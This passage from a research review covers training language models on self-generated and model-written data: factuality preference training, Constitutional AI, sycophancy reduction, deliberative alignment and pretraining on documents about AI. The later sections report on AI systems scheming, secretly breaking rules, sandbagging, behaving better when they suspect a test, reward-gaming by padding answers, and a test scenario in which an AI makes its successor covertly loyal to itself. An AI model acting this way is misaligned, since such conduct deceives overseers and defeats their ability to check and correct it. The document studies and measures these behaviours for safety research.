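Studies that found collapse usually trained small models on text they had generated without much care, while studies that found self-improvement usually combined capable models with well-designed prompts and filters. To separate these factors, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used capable models and a simple procedure. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In each of three rounds, a model wrote one billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It started each text with no prompt, or with 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

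Self-training did not improve either model. Across six benchmarks, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 after three rounds, depending on how its texts started, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. On Natural Questions, the most direct test of factual recall among the six, the smaller model lost between 1.2 and 3.0 points and the larger lost between 1.5 and 2.5.

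Perplexity on the original corpus was also higher after three rounds in every setting. The only contrary result was a fall in the larger model's perplexity, from 9.6 to 9.3, after one round. But a second measurement of the same model, in a control experiment, showed a slight rise, from 10.50 to 10.60, so the fall is probably not real.

The control experiment also shows that further training wasn't itself the problem. Training on one billion tokens from OLMo 2's midtraining corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's unchanged. The results of a second control, which used text from the original pretraining corpus, are harder to believe. The smaller model's average rose by more than six points, mostly because its score on one reading test jumped by 19, while the larger model's average fell slightly.

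Filtering by perplexity didn't help. Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller model generate three times as much text as training required, then kept the third that was most predictable to the model, least predictable or in between. The model's average score after one round was 59.5 to 59.9. This isn't surprising, because the filter uses only information the model already has. They also found no consistent relation between the variety of the generated text and the benchmark scores. They blame the text's quality instead, since GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the smaller model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

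A loss of one or two points is a mild collapse, and these models trained for only three rounds. A much smaller model fared far worse in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on continuations of web text written by its own latest version, without using a judge. After this training, an LLM judge preferred its writing to the original model's in only 2% of comparisons on ordinary text. The model had started to produce meaningless strings of words and symbols, although these were safe.

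The experiment by Luo and colleagues looks like a contrary result, because their models improved over several rounds. In their method, KITE, a model writes new questions about skills it is weak at, and the researchers keep those on which its sampled answers disagree moderately. The average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% after training on human data.

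However, a strong external model checked and normalised the answers. In every round, the researchers also fine-tuned the same starting model on all the data verified so far, including their initial set. Because the method used a checker and accumulated data, the result doesn't contradict Nakamura and colleagues. Even a simpler way of writing questions, with the same checker, produced a slight gain, to 71.5%.

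When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data without careful selection, the model got better at some types of mathematics problem it could already do, such as those about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra. An average score can hide the losses.

### Preference pairs from a fact-checker

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, added a checker for facts. Their procedure has five steps:

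1. Llama 1 with 7 billion parameters writes several answers to each prompt. For biographies it wrote ten answers about each of 296 well-known people, and for medicine it wrote six answers to each of six questions about 150 conditions.
2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact.
3. A checker scores each claim. In one version, a Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking decides whether the relevant Wikipedia article supports the claim, a procedure called FActScore. In the other version there is no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, Llama 1 answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers in the largest group that agree.
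4. The average over its claims gives each answer a score. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

Take two answers about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. According to answer A, he was born in Paris, was born in 1955, plays the cello and studied at Harvard. Answer B agrees about Paris and Harvard but gives 1951 as the year and the flute as the instrument. A reference text would support all four claims in A and two in B, so the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, and A becomes the preferred answer. The loss on this pair starts at about 0.69. If training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers B's by 3, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss becomes

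$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[2-(-3)]\big)=-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.47$$

The label applies to whole answers, so training also makes B's true statement about Paris less likely in that context. *Mask-DPO* (2025) refines the method by training only on the correct facts in the preferred answer and the incorrect content in the rejected one.

The version without a reference text would score A and B about equally. Both answers lead to the same questions, such as which instrument Ma plays. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the score depends on how consistently the model answers those questions, not on whether the claim matches the usual answer. If Llama says "cello" 19 times out of 20, the claim that Ma plays the flute scores 0.95. This version therefore mostly rewards answers that keep to subjects on which the model is consistent.

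Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on people and medical conditions that did not appear in the training prompts. When trained with the Wikipedia checker, Llama 2 had an error rate 58% lower than its official chat version on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. These models are long obsolete, but the result showed that a small set of automatically labelled answers could substantially change how often a model states falsehoods. Only the Llama 1 experiments are self-training, since Llama 2 learned from answers that Llama 1 had written.

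The models can't have learned facts about the test subjects from this training, because the verdicts all concerned other people and conditions. Training must have changed which stored facts and guesses the models put into their answers, more by drawing out knowledge or holding back guesses than by adding content.

FActScore provided both the training labels and most of the test scores, so the models might have learned to score higher on FActScore without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues had people check some of Llama 1's answers, and these checks confirmed that accuracy had improved, from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. FActScore showed about the same gain on biographies but overstated the gain on medical questions, at 27 points rather than 18.

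The training also made the answers sound less human. The models wrote simpler, more direct sentences and sometimes gave events in a person's life out of order. GPT-4 rated the fact-checked model's answers as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama 1. Accuracy rose while at least one aspect of style got worse, so greater fluency can't explain the gain.

### Why ordinary alignment training can add false claims

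The usual process of turning a base model into an assistant can lower its factual precision. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this with Llama 2 70B in *FLAME*. When they showed the base model five example biographies and asked for more, 53.1% of the claims it wrote were supported, as measured by FActScore. The share fell to 44.7% after fine-tuning on 3,200 answers written by people, and to 42.3% after a further stage with preference pairs that rewarded helpfulness.

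Correct claims per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1 and then 24.6, but unsupported claims rose faster, from 13.5 to 26.8 and then 35.0. Each stage taught the model to write more, but it had too few reliable facts to fill the extra length. The model itself had rated which answers were more helpful, and it tended to favour long, detailed ones.

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy during fine-tuning partly to unfamiliar facts, the effect that Gekhman and colleagues isolated. They tested this in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B, whose biographies had a precision of 39.1%. Giving the model relevant Wikipedia passages raised this to 55.4%. Fine-tuning it on these more accurate biographies lowered its unaided precision to 35.7%, slightly worse than the 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory.

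The difference was much larger with preference pairs. When Lin and colleagues paired two of the model's own biographies and preferred the one with the higher FActScore, precision rose to 41.6%. When they always preferred the biography written with Wikipedia over the one written from memory, precision fell to 23.5%, correct claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7, and unsupported claims rose from 22.0 to 34.9.

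In the second experiment, the preferred answers were more accurate, but they were also more specific because they were written with a source at hand. The model seems to have learned to be specific without having a source. When the same model writes both answers from memory, they differ less in style, so accuracy better predicts which one the checker will prefer.

FLAME applies this to general alignment training. For the roughly 1,000 of the 3,200 instructions that called for facts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers with answers from the base model. They then added 4,211 fact-checked preference pairs to about 18,600 pairs for helpfulness. Precision on biographies was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for standard training and 53.1% for the base model, which wrote much less. An LLM judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, so the two were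 about equally helpful.

FLAME training changed how the model described people it knew little about. When asked about the actress Marianne McAndrew, the conventionally trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

The checker that labelled the training pairs agreed only loosely with human annotators. When Lin and colleagues compared its ranking of answers by number of errors with a ranking based on human annotations, the Kendall correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Training on its labels still helped, which suggests that individual labels don't have to be reliable, as long as their errors don't all favour the same kind of answer.

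### Rewarding detail and relevance as well as precision

Preference pairs collected in advance go out of date as the model changes. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, instead used online reinforcement learning. At every step, Llama 3.1 8B wrote four answers to a question, reasoning in writing before each one, and training made the above-average answers more likely. A checker called VeriScore extracted the claims from each answer and looked for evidence with Google Search. The original VeriScore could take minutes per answer, so the researchers built a version that took under five seconds.

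Chen and colleagues had to choose the reward carefully because a model can score well on precision without being useful. It can state one safe fact and stop. If the reward also counts facts, it can add true statements about something else. In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. They therefore proposed a reward with three terms:

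$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. The third adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge rates the answer better overall than the original model's. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how heavily detail and overall quality count.

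The researchers trained a model with each of several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
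| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model with the best precision and one of the highest counts of supported claims had the worst answers, according to the judge. Chen and colleagues found that the model padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant. Their main model uses only precision and quality, without the detail term.

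Precision alone didn't make the model's answers less detailed here, although Chen and colleagues warn that it can. The reason may be the 1 in the first term's denominator. With it, an answer with a single correct claim earns only 0.5, while one with 20 correct claims out of 20 earns 0.95, so the term already rewards giving more than one fact.

This time, training and testing used different models to score the answers. The training reward came from VeriScore with Llama 3.3 70B, while the test results came from the original VeriScore, which uses smaller fine-tuned models. The quality judge also changed, from Llama 3.1 8B in training to GPT-4o in testing. These changes make it less likely that the trained model had only learned one judge's quirks, but both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure, and no people checked the answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) is an example of later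 work that compares newer methods with rewards that include detail and relevance.

Precision was still low on hard questions. For biographies it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so the search-based checker found no support for more than half of the trained model's claims.

### Checking during pretraining, or to a level the user sets

Tan and colleagues moved the checking to an earlier stage. They split web documents into chunks of 128 tokens. The 1.4-billion-parameter model writes 16 continuations of the preceding text, and GPT-OSS-120B, a far stronger model, labels each one as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one. The stronger model uses the original human continuation as a reference and also rates overall quality. The smaller model then trains to prefer the best continuation over the worst.

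The average score on a group of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary further pretraining on the same corpus. But GPT-OSS-120B also judged most of these tests, and during training it was instructed to ignore off-topic content and not to count unusual but plausible statements as hallucinations. A model could score well by writing fluent text that makes few definite claims. Tan and colleagues don't report how many correct claims the model made.

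Multiple-choice tests offer a partial check because they don't use the judge. The score on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 22.4% to 27.7%, but the MMLU score rose only from 26.4% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably became less likely to favour falsehoods without learning much. Training it for safety didn't make it more factual, and training it for factuality didn't make it safer, so a developer who wants both has to reward both. The method is called self-improving pretraining, but the judgments came from a model with many times more parameters than the one being trained.

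In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how reliable an answer should be. They created training examples by removing claims from a model's own answers. Mistral 7B wrote a biography, GPT-4 split it into claims, and Mistral estimated the probability that each claim was true. The procedure then removed the least certain claims until the rest met a target FActScore, such as 80% correct, and GPT-4 joined them into a paragraph.

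Suppose a biography has ten claims, six of them correct. Removing the five the model is least certain about might take out three false claims and two correct ones. The remaining five would be 80% correct, but the biography would have four correct claims instead of six. If the model were always less certain about false claims than correct ones, it could reach 80% without removing any correct claims.

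After fine-tuning on 3,302 examples of this kind, Mistral met the 80% target in 18.7% of biographies, up from 15.9% without an instruction about reliability. For the 90% target the figure rose from 5.5% to 12.6%, and for fully correct biographies from 0% to 23.6%. Asking the original model for more reliable answers didn't help. The trained model responds to the instruction but still misses the target most of the time. It met the target more often when asked for 100% than for 90%, even though a fully correct answer meets both. This may be because asking for complete certainty leads to much shorter answers.

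The published results can't settle that question. Gong and colleagues describe informativeness in their introduction as the amount of supported content, but in their section on metrics they count all claims, "whether correct or not". They report that the trained model gave more information at the same level of factuality, though they say the gap wasn't large. They used FActScore both in building the training data and in scoring.

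### Whether the models only say less

The main objection to all of this work is that precision can rise because a model makes fewer claims. We can test this directly in the studies that report counts. Each cell in the table gives the number for the comparison model, then the number for the model trained with a checker. Tian and colleagues compare against ordinary fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues against standard alignment training, and Chen and colleagues against the original assistant. "Unsupported" claims are those for which the checker found no evidence, and a few may be true.

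| Study and test | Correct claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Error rate (%) | Checker used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 1, biographies | 13.8, 14.8 | 12.2, 3.8 | 43.2, 18.8 | same as in training |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2, biographies | 12.2, 17.1 | 5.2, 2.0 | 29.9, 10.5 | same as in training |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 2, medicine | 11.8, 12.5 | 6.8, 3.5 | 36.5, 21.7 | same as in training |
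| Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 70B, biographies | 24.6, 25.9 | 35.0, 28.5 | 57.7, 52.1 | similar to training |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, six tests | 23.5, 29.0 | 22.1, 10.8 | 55.0, 31.9 | same method, other models |

In every row, the number of correct claims rose and the number of unsupported ones fell, so the objection fails in its simplest form. However, the result depends on the comparison model. Llama 2's official chat version made 19.0 correct claims per biography, more than the 17.1 made by Tian and colleagues' model, but it also made three times as many errors.

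The objection is stronger for some other training methods. Without a reference text, Tian and colleagues' method lowered Llama 1's correct claims per biography from 13.8 to 10.6. When Lin and colleagues trained on fact-checked pairs without the helpfulness pairs, their model made 19.8 correct claims, compared with 24.6 for standard training, and the judge preferred its answers in only 40.8% of comparisons. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the most precise of ten answers, precision rose by 10.9 points but correct claims fell by a quarter.

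A model that says less may still have learned something useful. Dropping claims at random would leave precision unchanged on average. After training without a reference text, Llama 1 made 3.2 fewer correct claims per biography and 9.2 fewer unsupported ones, so most of the claims it dropped were unsupported. For a reader who can't check the answer, it is worth losing some correct claims to avoid more unsupported ones. This resembles abstaining on individual claims.

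A count of correct claims has its own weakness, which Chen and colleagues' padded answers make plain: it gives a trivial or irrelevant truth the same weight as an important one. A better measure would start from what the answer ought to contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines recall in this way:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant correct facts that the answer states}}{\text{all relevant correct facts}}$$

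Nobody has a complete list of facts for an open question, so the method uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a separate model that scores truthfulness. It rewards the model for knowledge that the base model can already express and that a checker has verified. That is probably the right standard for training that adds so little new content.

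## Model-written critiques, preferences and safety reasoning

An automatic fact-checker can compare a claim about someone's birthplace with a source. But whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgment, so developers have to choose a standard. They can pay people to compare answers using that standard, or they can write it down and have a language model apply it, which takes far less human work. In the second case, the model writes both the training text and the verdicts on it, and the written standard is the main information from outside the model.

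### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the best-known method of this kind, which they developed at Anthropic. They started with an assistant that human feedback had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage turns its answers into new training text:

1. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant agrees and recommends an app.
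2. A fixed instruction asks the assistant to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes a critique, which points out that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The critique and revision are repeated until there are four revisions, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
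5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the request paired with the revised answers, without the draft or the critiques. They add ordinary helpful answers so that the model stays useful.

Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 requests, of which a model had written more than three quarters.

The second stage produces preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the wifi request, A and B. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each option. Suppose it gives 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.8 and 0.2. A preference model then learns to give each answer a score $r$, by lowering the loss

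$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where $p$ is 0.8. The loss is smallest when A's score is about 1.39 higher than B's. If the verdict had been 0.55, the best gap would be only 0.20, so doubtful verdicts have less influence. Rounding the verdicts to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

The method automates only the judgments about harm. The preference model also learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

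#### What the ratings showed

Crowd workers chatted with two models at a time and chose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the original helpful assistant but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both, at a similar level of helpfulness.

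These results are based on preference ratings, and the comparison may have favoured the new method. The researchers told workers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The competing model was trained on older human labels, which were collected without that instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the new method's advantage may therefore come from the change of standard, regardless of whether people or a model applied it. Still, this is an argument for written principles, because a developer can change the standard by revising a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

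The principles may have added little. Using more of them didn't improve harmlessness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised their answers about as well without them. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and in its fourth critique the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The most likely explanation is that the model already had a good idea of what people consider harmful, and a general instruction was enough to make it apply that knowledge.

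Some of what the models learned in the second stage was only style. Models trained for too long added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful requests. The workers' conversations also resembled the training prompts, so it is hard to know how far the change extended to unfamiliar situations, as with the lower toxicity of the imitation models.

### Whether the feedback or the teacher deserves the credit

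Developers of open models adopted a simpler version of this recipe, in which a student model imitates a strong assistant's answers and then trains on preferences from a strong judge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that the answers typically came from GPT-3.5 and the preferences from GPT-4. The second stage therefore introduced both feedback from a stronger model and a new kind of training.

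To separate the two effects, they trained several base models on the same set of about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts. In the usual setup, each model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. GPT-4 also judged the finished models by comparing their answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

For some base models, adding feedback after imitating GPT-3.5 raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But imitating GPT-4's answers without feedback did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

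GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and to score the test. This should have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the result is more convincing because they did not win.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified problem with 100 possible answers. If $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's probability of giving answer $a$ and $r(a)$ is the learned reward, training on preferences leads to

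$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_s(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

This formula only reweights answers the student already gives. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4. This matters a lot for an answer the student already gives 5% of the time, but an answer it gives once in a million attempts stays very rare. Imitating a better teacher can directly make such an answer common.

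The explanation fits the case where the student had seen only GPT-3.5's answers. It fits less well when GPT-4 played both roles, because every training pair included an answer by GPT-4. GPT-4 probably preferred that answer to the student's in most pairs, so the student could learn little from the labels that it couldn't have learned by imitation.

Sharma and colleagues' result doesn't refute Constitutional AI, because they measured how well models follow instructions, not whether they avoid harm. Bai and colleagues' raters also found an improvement from the second stage, which didn't introduce a stronger teacher. But crediting AI feedback for a better model requires a comparison with a control model trained to imitate a teacher as strong as the judge. Neither study shows what happened to factual accuracy. As described earlier, Lin and colleagues found that training on preference pairs for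 helpfulness lowered the precision of a model's biographies.

### Sycophancy, scored against known answers

Some behaviour can be tested without asking for anyone's preference. For example, a model that agrees with a user's false statement is wrong. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest model disagreed with the sums almost every time, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sums.

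The training text was written by a program that filled in a template, not by a language model, so it was synthetic in a looser sense than elsewhere. Its facts came from 17 existing datasets with labelled answers. In one example, the user is a linguistics professor who disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the model should agree with the claim. In other examples the user is right. The user's opinion therefore doesn't help predict the answer, and the model can reduce its loss only by relying on what it knows about the claim.

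This works only for claims the model can judge. On unfamiliar claims, training may teach it to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues' experiments suggest. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on the claims without showing it the user's opinion, and removed those it got wrong. After training with this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected almost all the false sums, but when trained without the filter it behaved erratically.

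After filtered training, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums, whatever the user said. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every one. The researchers suspect it had been guessing even on the claims that passed the filter. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer, the four models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before. Scores on MMLU did not fall.

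The improvement extended to arithmetic and matters of opinion, though the training text contained neither. It is less clear whether it extended to new kinds of conversation, because the tests used the same prompt format as the training text. Wei and colleagues say they don't know whether the results hold for other formats. Free conversation is a harder test. In preliminary trials, Wei and colleagues found little sycophancy in ChatGPT and Bard, but *FIGS* later found that current assistants are often sycophantic, so a good score in one format is weak evidence about other formats.

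They also tested only false sums, so a model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score. The training examples make this behaviour unlikely, because they include both agreeing and disagreeing answers. A test with correct sums would have shown whether the models did this, but they couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when the user gave no opinion.

### Reasoning about written rules

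In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training text but don't appear in it, so the model has to learn them from examples. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes teaching a reasoning model the rules themselves.

A model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning about how the rules apply, followed by an answer. A judge model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the rules from the prompt and fine-tune a student model on the request, reasoning and answer. To reproduce the reasoning, the student has to recall the rules. The judge then scores the student's answers against the rules during reinforcement learning.

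This is close to grounded generation, with a rulebook as the source document. For the wifi request, the reasoning might cite a rule against helping people break into others' networks, note that helping someone secure their own network is allowed, and conclude that the response should offer that instead. A student that learns to reason this way could handle a request unlike any in its training data. But it could instead learn to recite rules without applying them well, so it needs testing on unfamiliar cases.

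#### A test with covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's reasoning models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

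That is a very large reduction, and it concerns what the model did rather than which answers people liked. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness makes covert actions less common, and that they become more common without it, so they couldn't rule out that it accounts for part of the reduction.

How large a part is unknown. A model that follows the rules only when it suspects a test would get the same score as one that has learned to follow them. The 0.4% figure is therefore best read as a rate under test conditions, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

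### Rewarding good conduct in realistic situations

OpenAI tried a broader approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Given a description of one trait and one domain, a language model wrote a conversation to test that trait. The researchers steered it towards cases with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, where neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough.

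In one scenario, important visitors will arrive at a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter. Changing them requires a software update, and most of the robots are busy. Each scenario comes with criteria for a good answer, which here are to look for the least risky option, limit any update to a few robots on chargers, specify when to stop it and acknowledge the remaining risk. Reinforcement learning then rewarded this kind of conduct. The researchers don't identify the grader that scored answers during training.

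These scenarios made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. Training for a baseline model used only standard data and the same amount of computing power. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in a shorter account that they hadn't first trained the model on synthetic documents to bring out the behaviour.

#### Gains on other tests

On new scenarios for seven of the traits, the trained model scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. More important, it also beat the baseline on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, cheating, safety, health advice and similar matters. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in the trained model's favour on 30 and against it on three. This breadth matters because alignment tests don't all measure the same thing. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores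 on different tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11.

As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The model-written scenarios were therefore not enough on their own. The useful information was in the criteria for judging the answers, which acted as the outside signal.

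Another model was trained only on scenarios about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including one with programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, where it scored 0.400 for not cheating, against the baseline's 0.136. These evaluations tested it on unfamiliar situations, so it is hard to argue that the model had only learned what good answers to particular questions look like.

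The main trained model also scored higher than the baseline on some tests of ability, by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on a software engineering benchmark. This suggests that the training did not weaken those abilities, but a general gain in capability could also have raised some of the model's alignment scores.

#### Refusals and awareness of tests

The trained model refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% on everyday conversations. To find out whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model refused. The trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11.0 points.

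However, seven of those 20 evaluations tested traits the model was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain works out to about 6 points. The gain was only 0.2 points on the test of scheming, and the model did slightly worse than the baseline on a test of deception in its reasoning. Refusing may be the right response in some of these tests, but when both models gave an answer, the trained model did no better than the baseline on those two.

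Awareness of being tested may also be a confound here. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real conversations, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test, or real conversations may have left less room for improvement. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out test awareness as part of the explanation.

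#### Results under pressure

Safety training can be shallow, so that a model behaves well by default but not under pressure. To test for this, Jagadeesh and colleagues added instructions that pushed the models towards bad medical or mental health responses, and one that encouraged careful medical advice. The table gives average scores on five health and mental health evaluations, where higher is better.

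| Added instruction | Baseline | Model trained on traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Towards bad medical responses | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Towards bad mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Towards careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful instructions lowered the trained model's scores much less than the baseline's. The helpful instruction improved both models by about the same amount, so the training didn't simply make the model ignore instructions. All five evaluations concerned health, though, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would respond to pressure to deceive or cheat in other settings.

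In a second experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On a test of health answers, the model trained on traits lost almost as much as its comparison model, 0.31 points against 0.35. The damage spread much less to its other behaviour, as measured by a general test of misalignment, where it lost 0.08 points against the comparison model's 0.36. But this comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits it rewarded.

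## Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI systems

OpenAI's trait training, like the other methods in the last section, began after a model had learned to predict text. By then the model has trained on a lot of writing about AI systems, from film plots in which they kill people to research papers on how they might deceive their developers. When a developer prompts the model to answer as an AI assistant, it may predict that the assistant behaves like the AI systems in that writing. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in 2025. If he is right, training on documents about well-behaved AI systems might produce better-behaved assistants.

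A simplified picture helps here. Suppose pretraining gives a model a stock of characters that an AI might turn out to be. If $x$ is a situation, $y$ an action and $k$ a character, then

$$P(y\mid x,\text{AI})=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{AI})\,P(y\mid x,k)$$

Suppose an AI that monitors computer code finds a security flaw. One character would hide the flaw 90% of the time, and another would hide it 5% of the time. If the model gives the first character a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.6, it predicts that the AI will hide the flaw 39% of the time. If the first character's weight drops to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9, the prediction falls to 13.5%.

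New documents could change the weights $P(k\mid\text{AI})$, which come closest to what people mean by a model's values. They could also change $P(y\mid x,k)$, the model's predictions of what a deceptive or an honest AI would do.

### The same model with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares four models whose training text differed in what it contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model used unfiltered text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two used the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

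To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either pass on the goals its developers specified or make the successor loyal to the AI's own values while making it look compliant. The bad option is always tempting because it would help an AI pursue almost any goal.

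The synthetic documents came from the same questions. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. The models wrote these as news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, so those questions serve as a held-out test.

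The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad option. Each model had a prompt describing it as an AI. "After" means after fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then on preference pairs, some of them about safety. Olmo 3 is a model of similar size trained without these documents.

| Text about AI | Targeted questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Targeted questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
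|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
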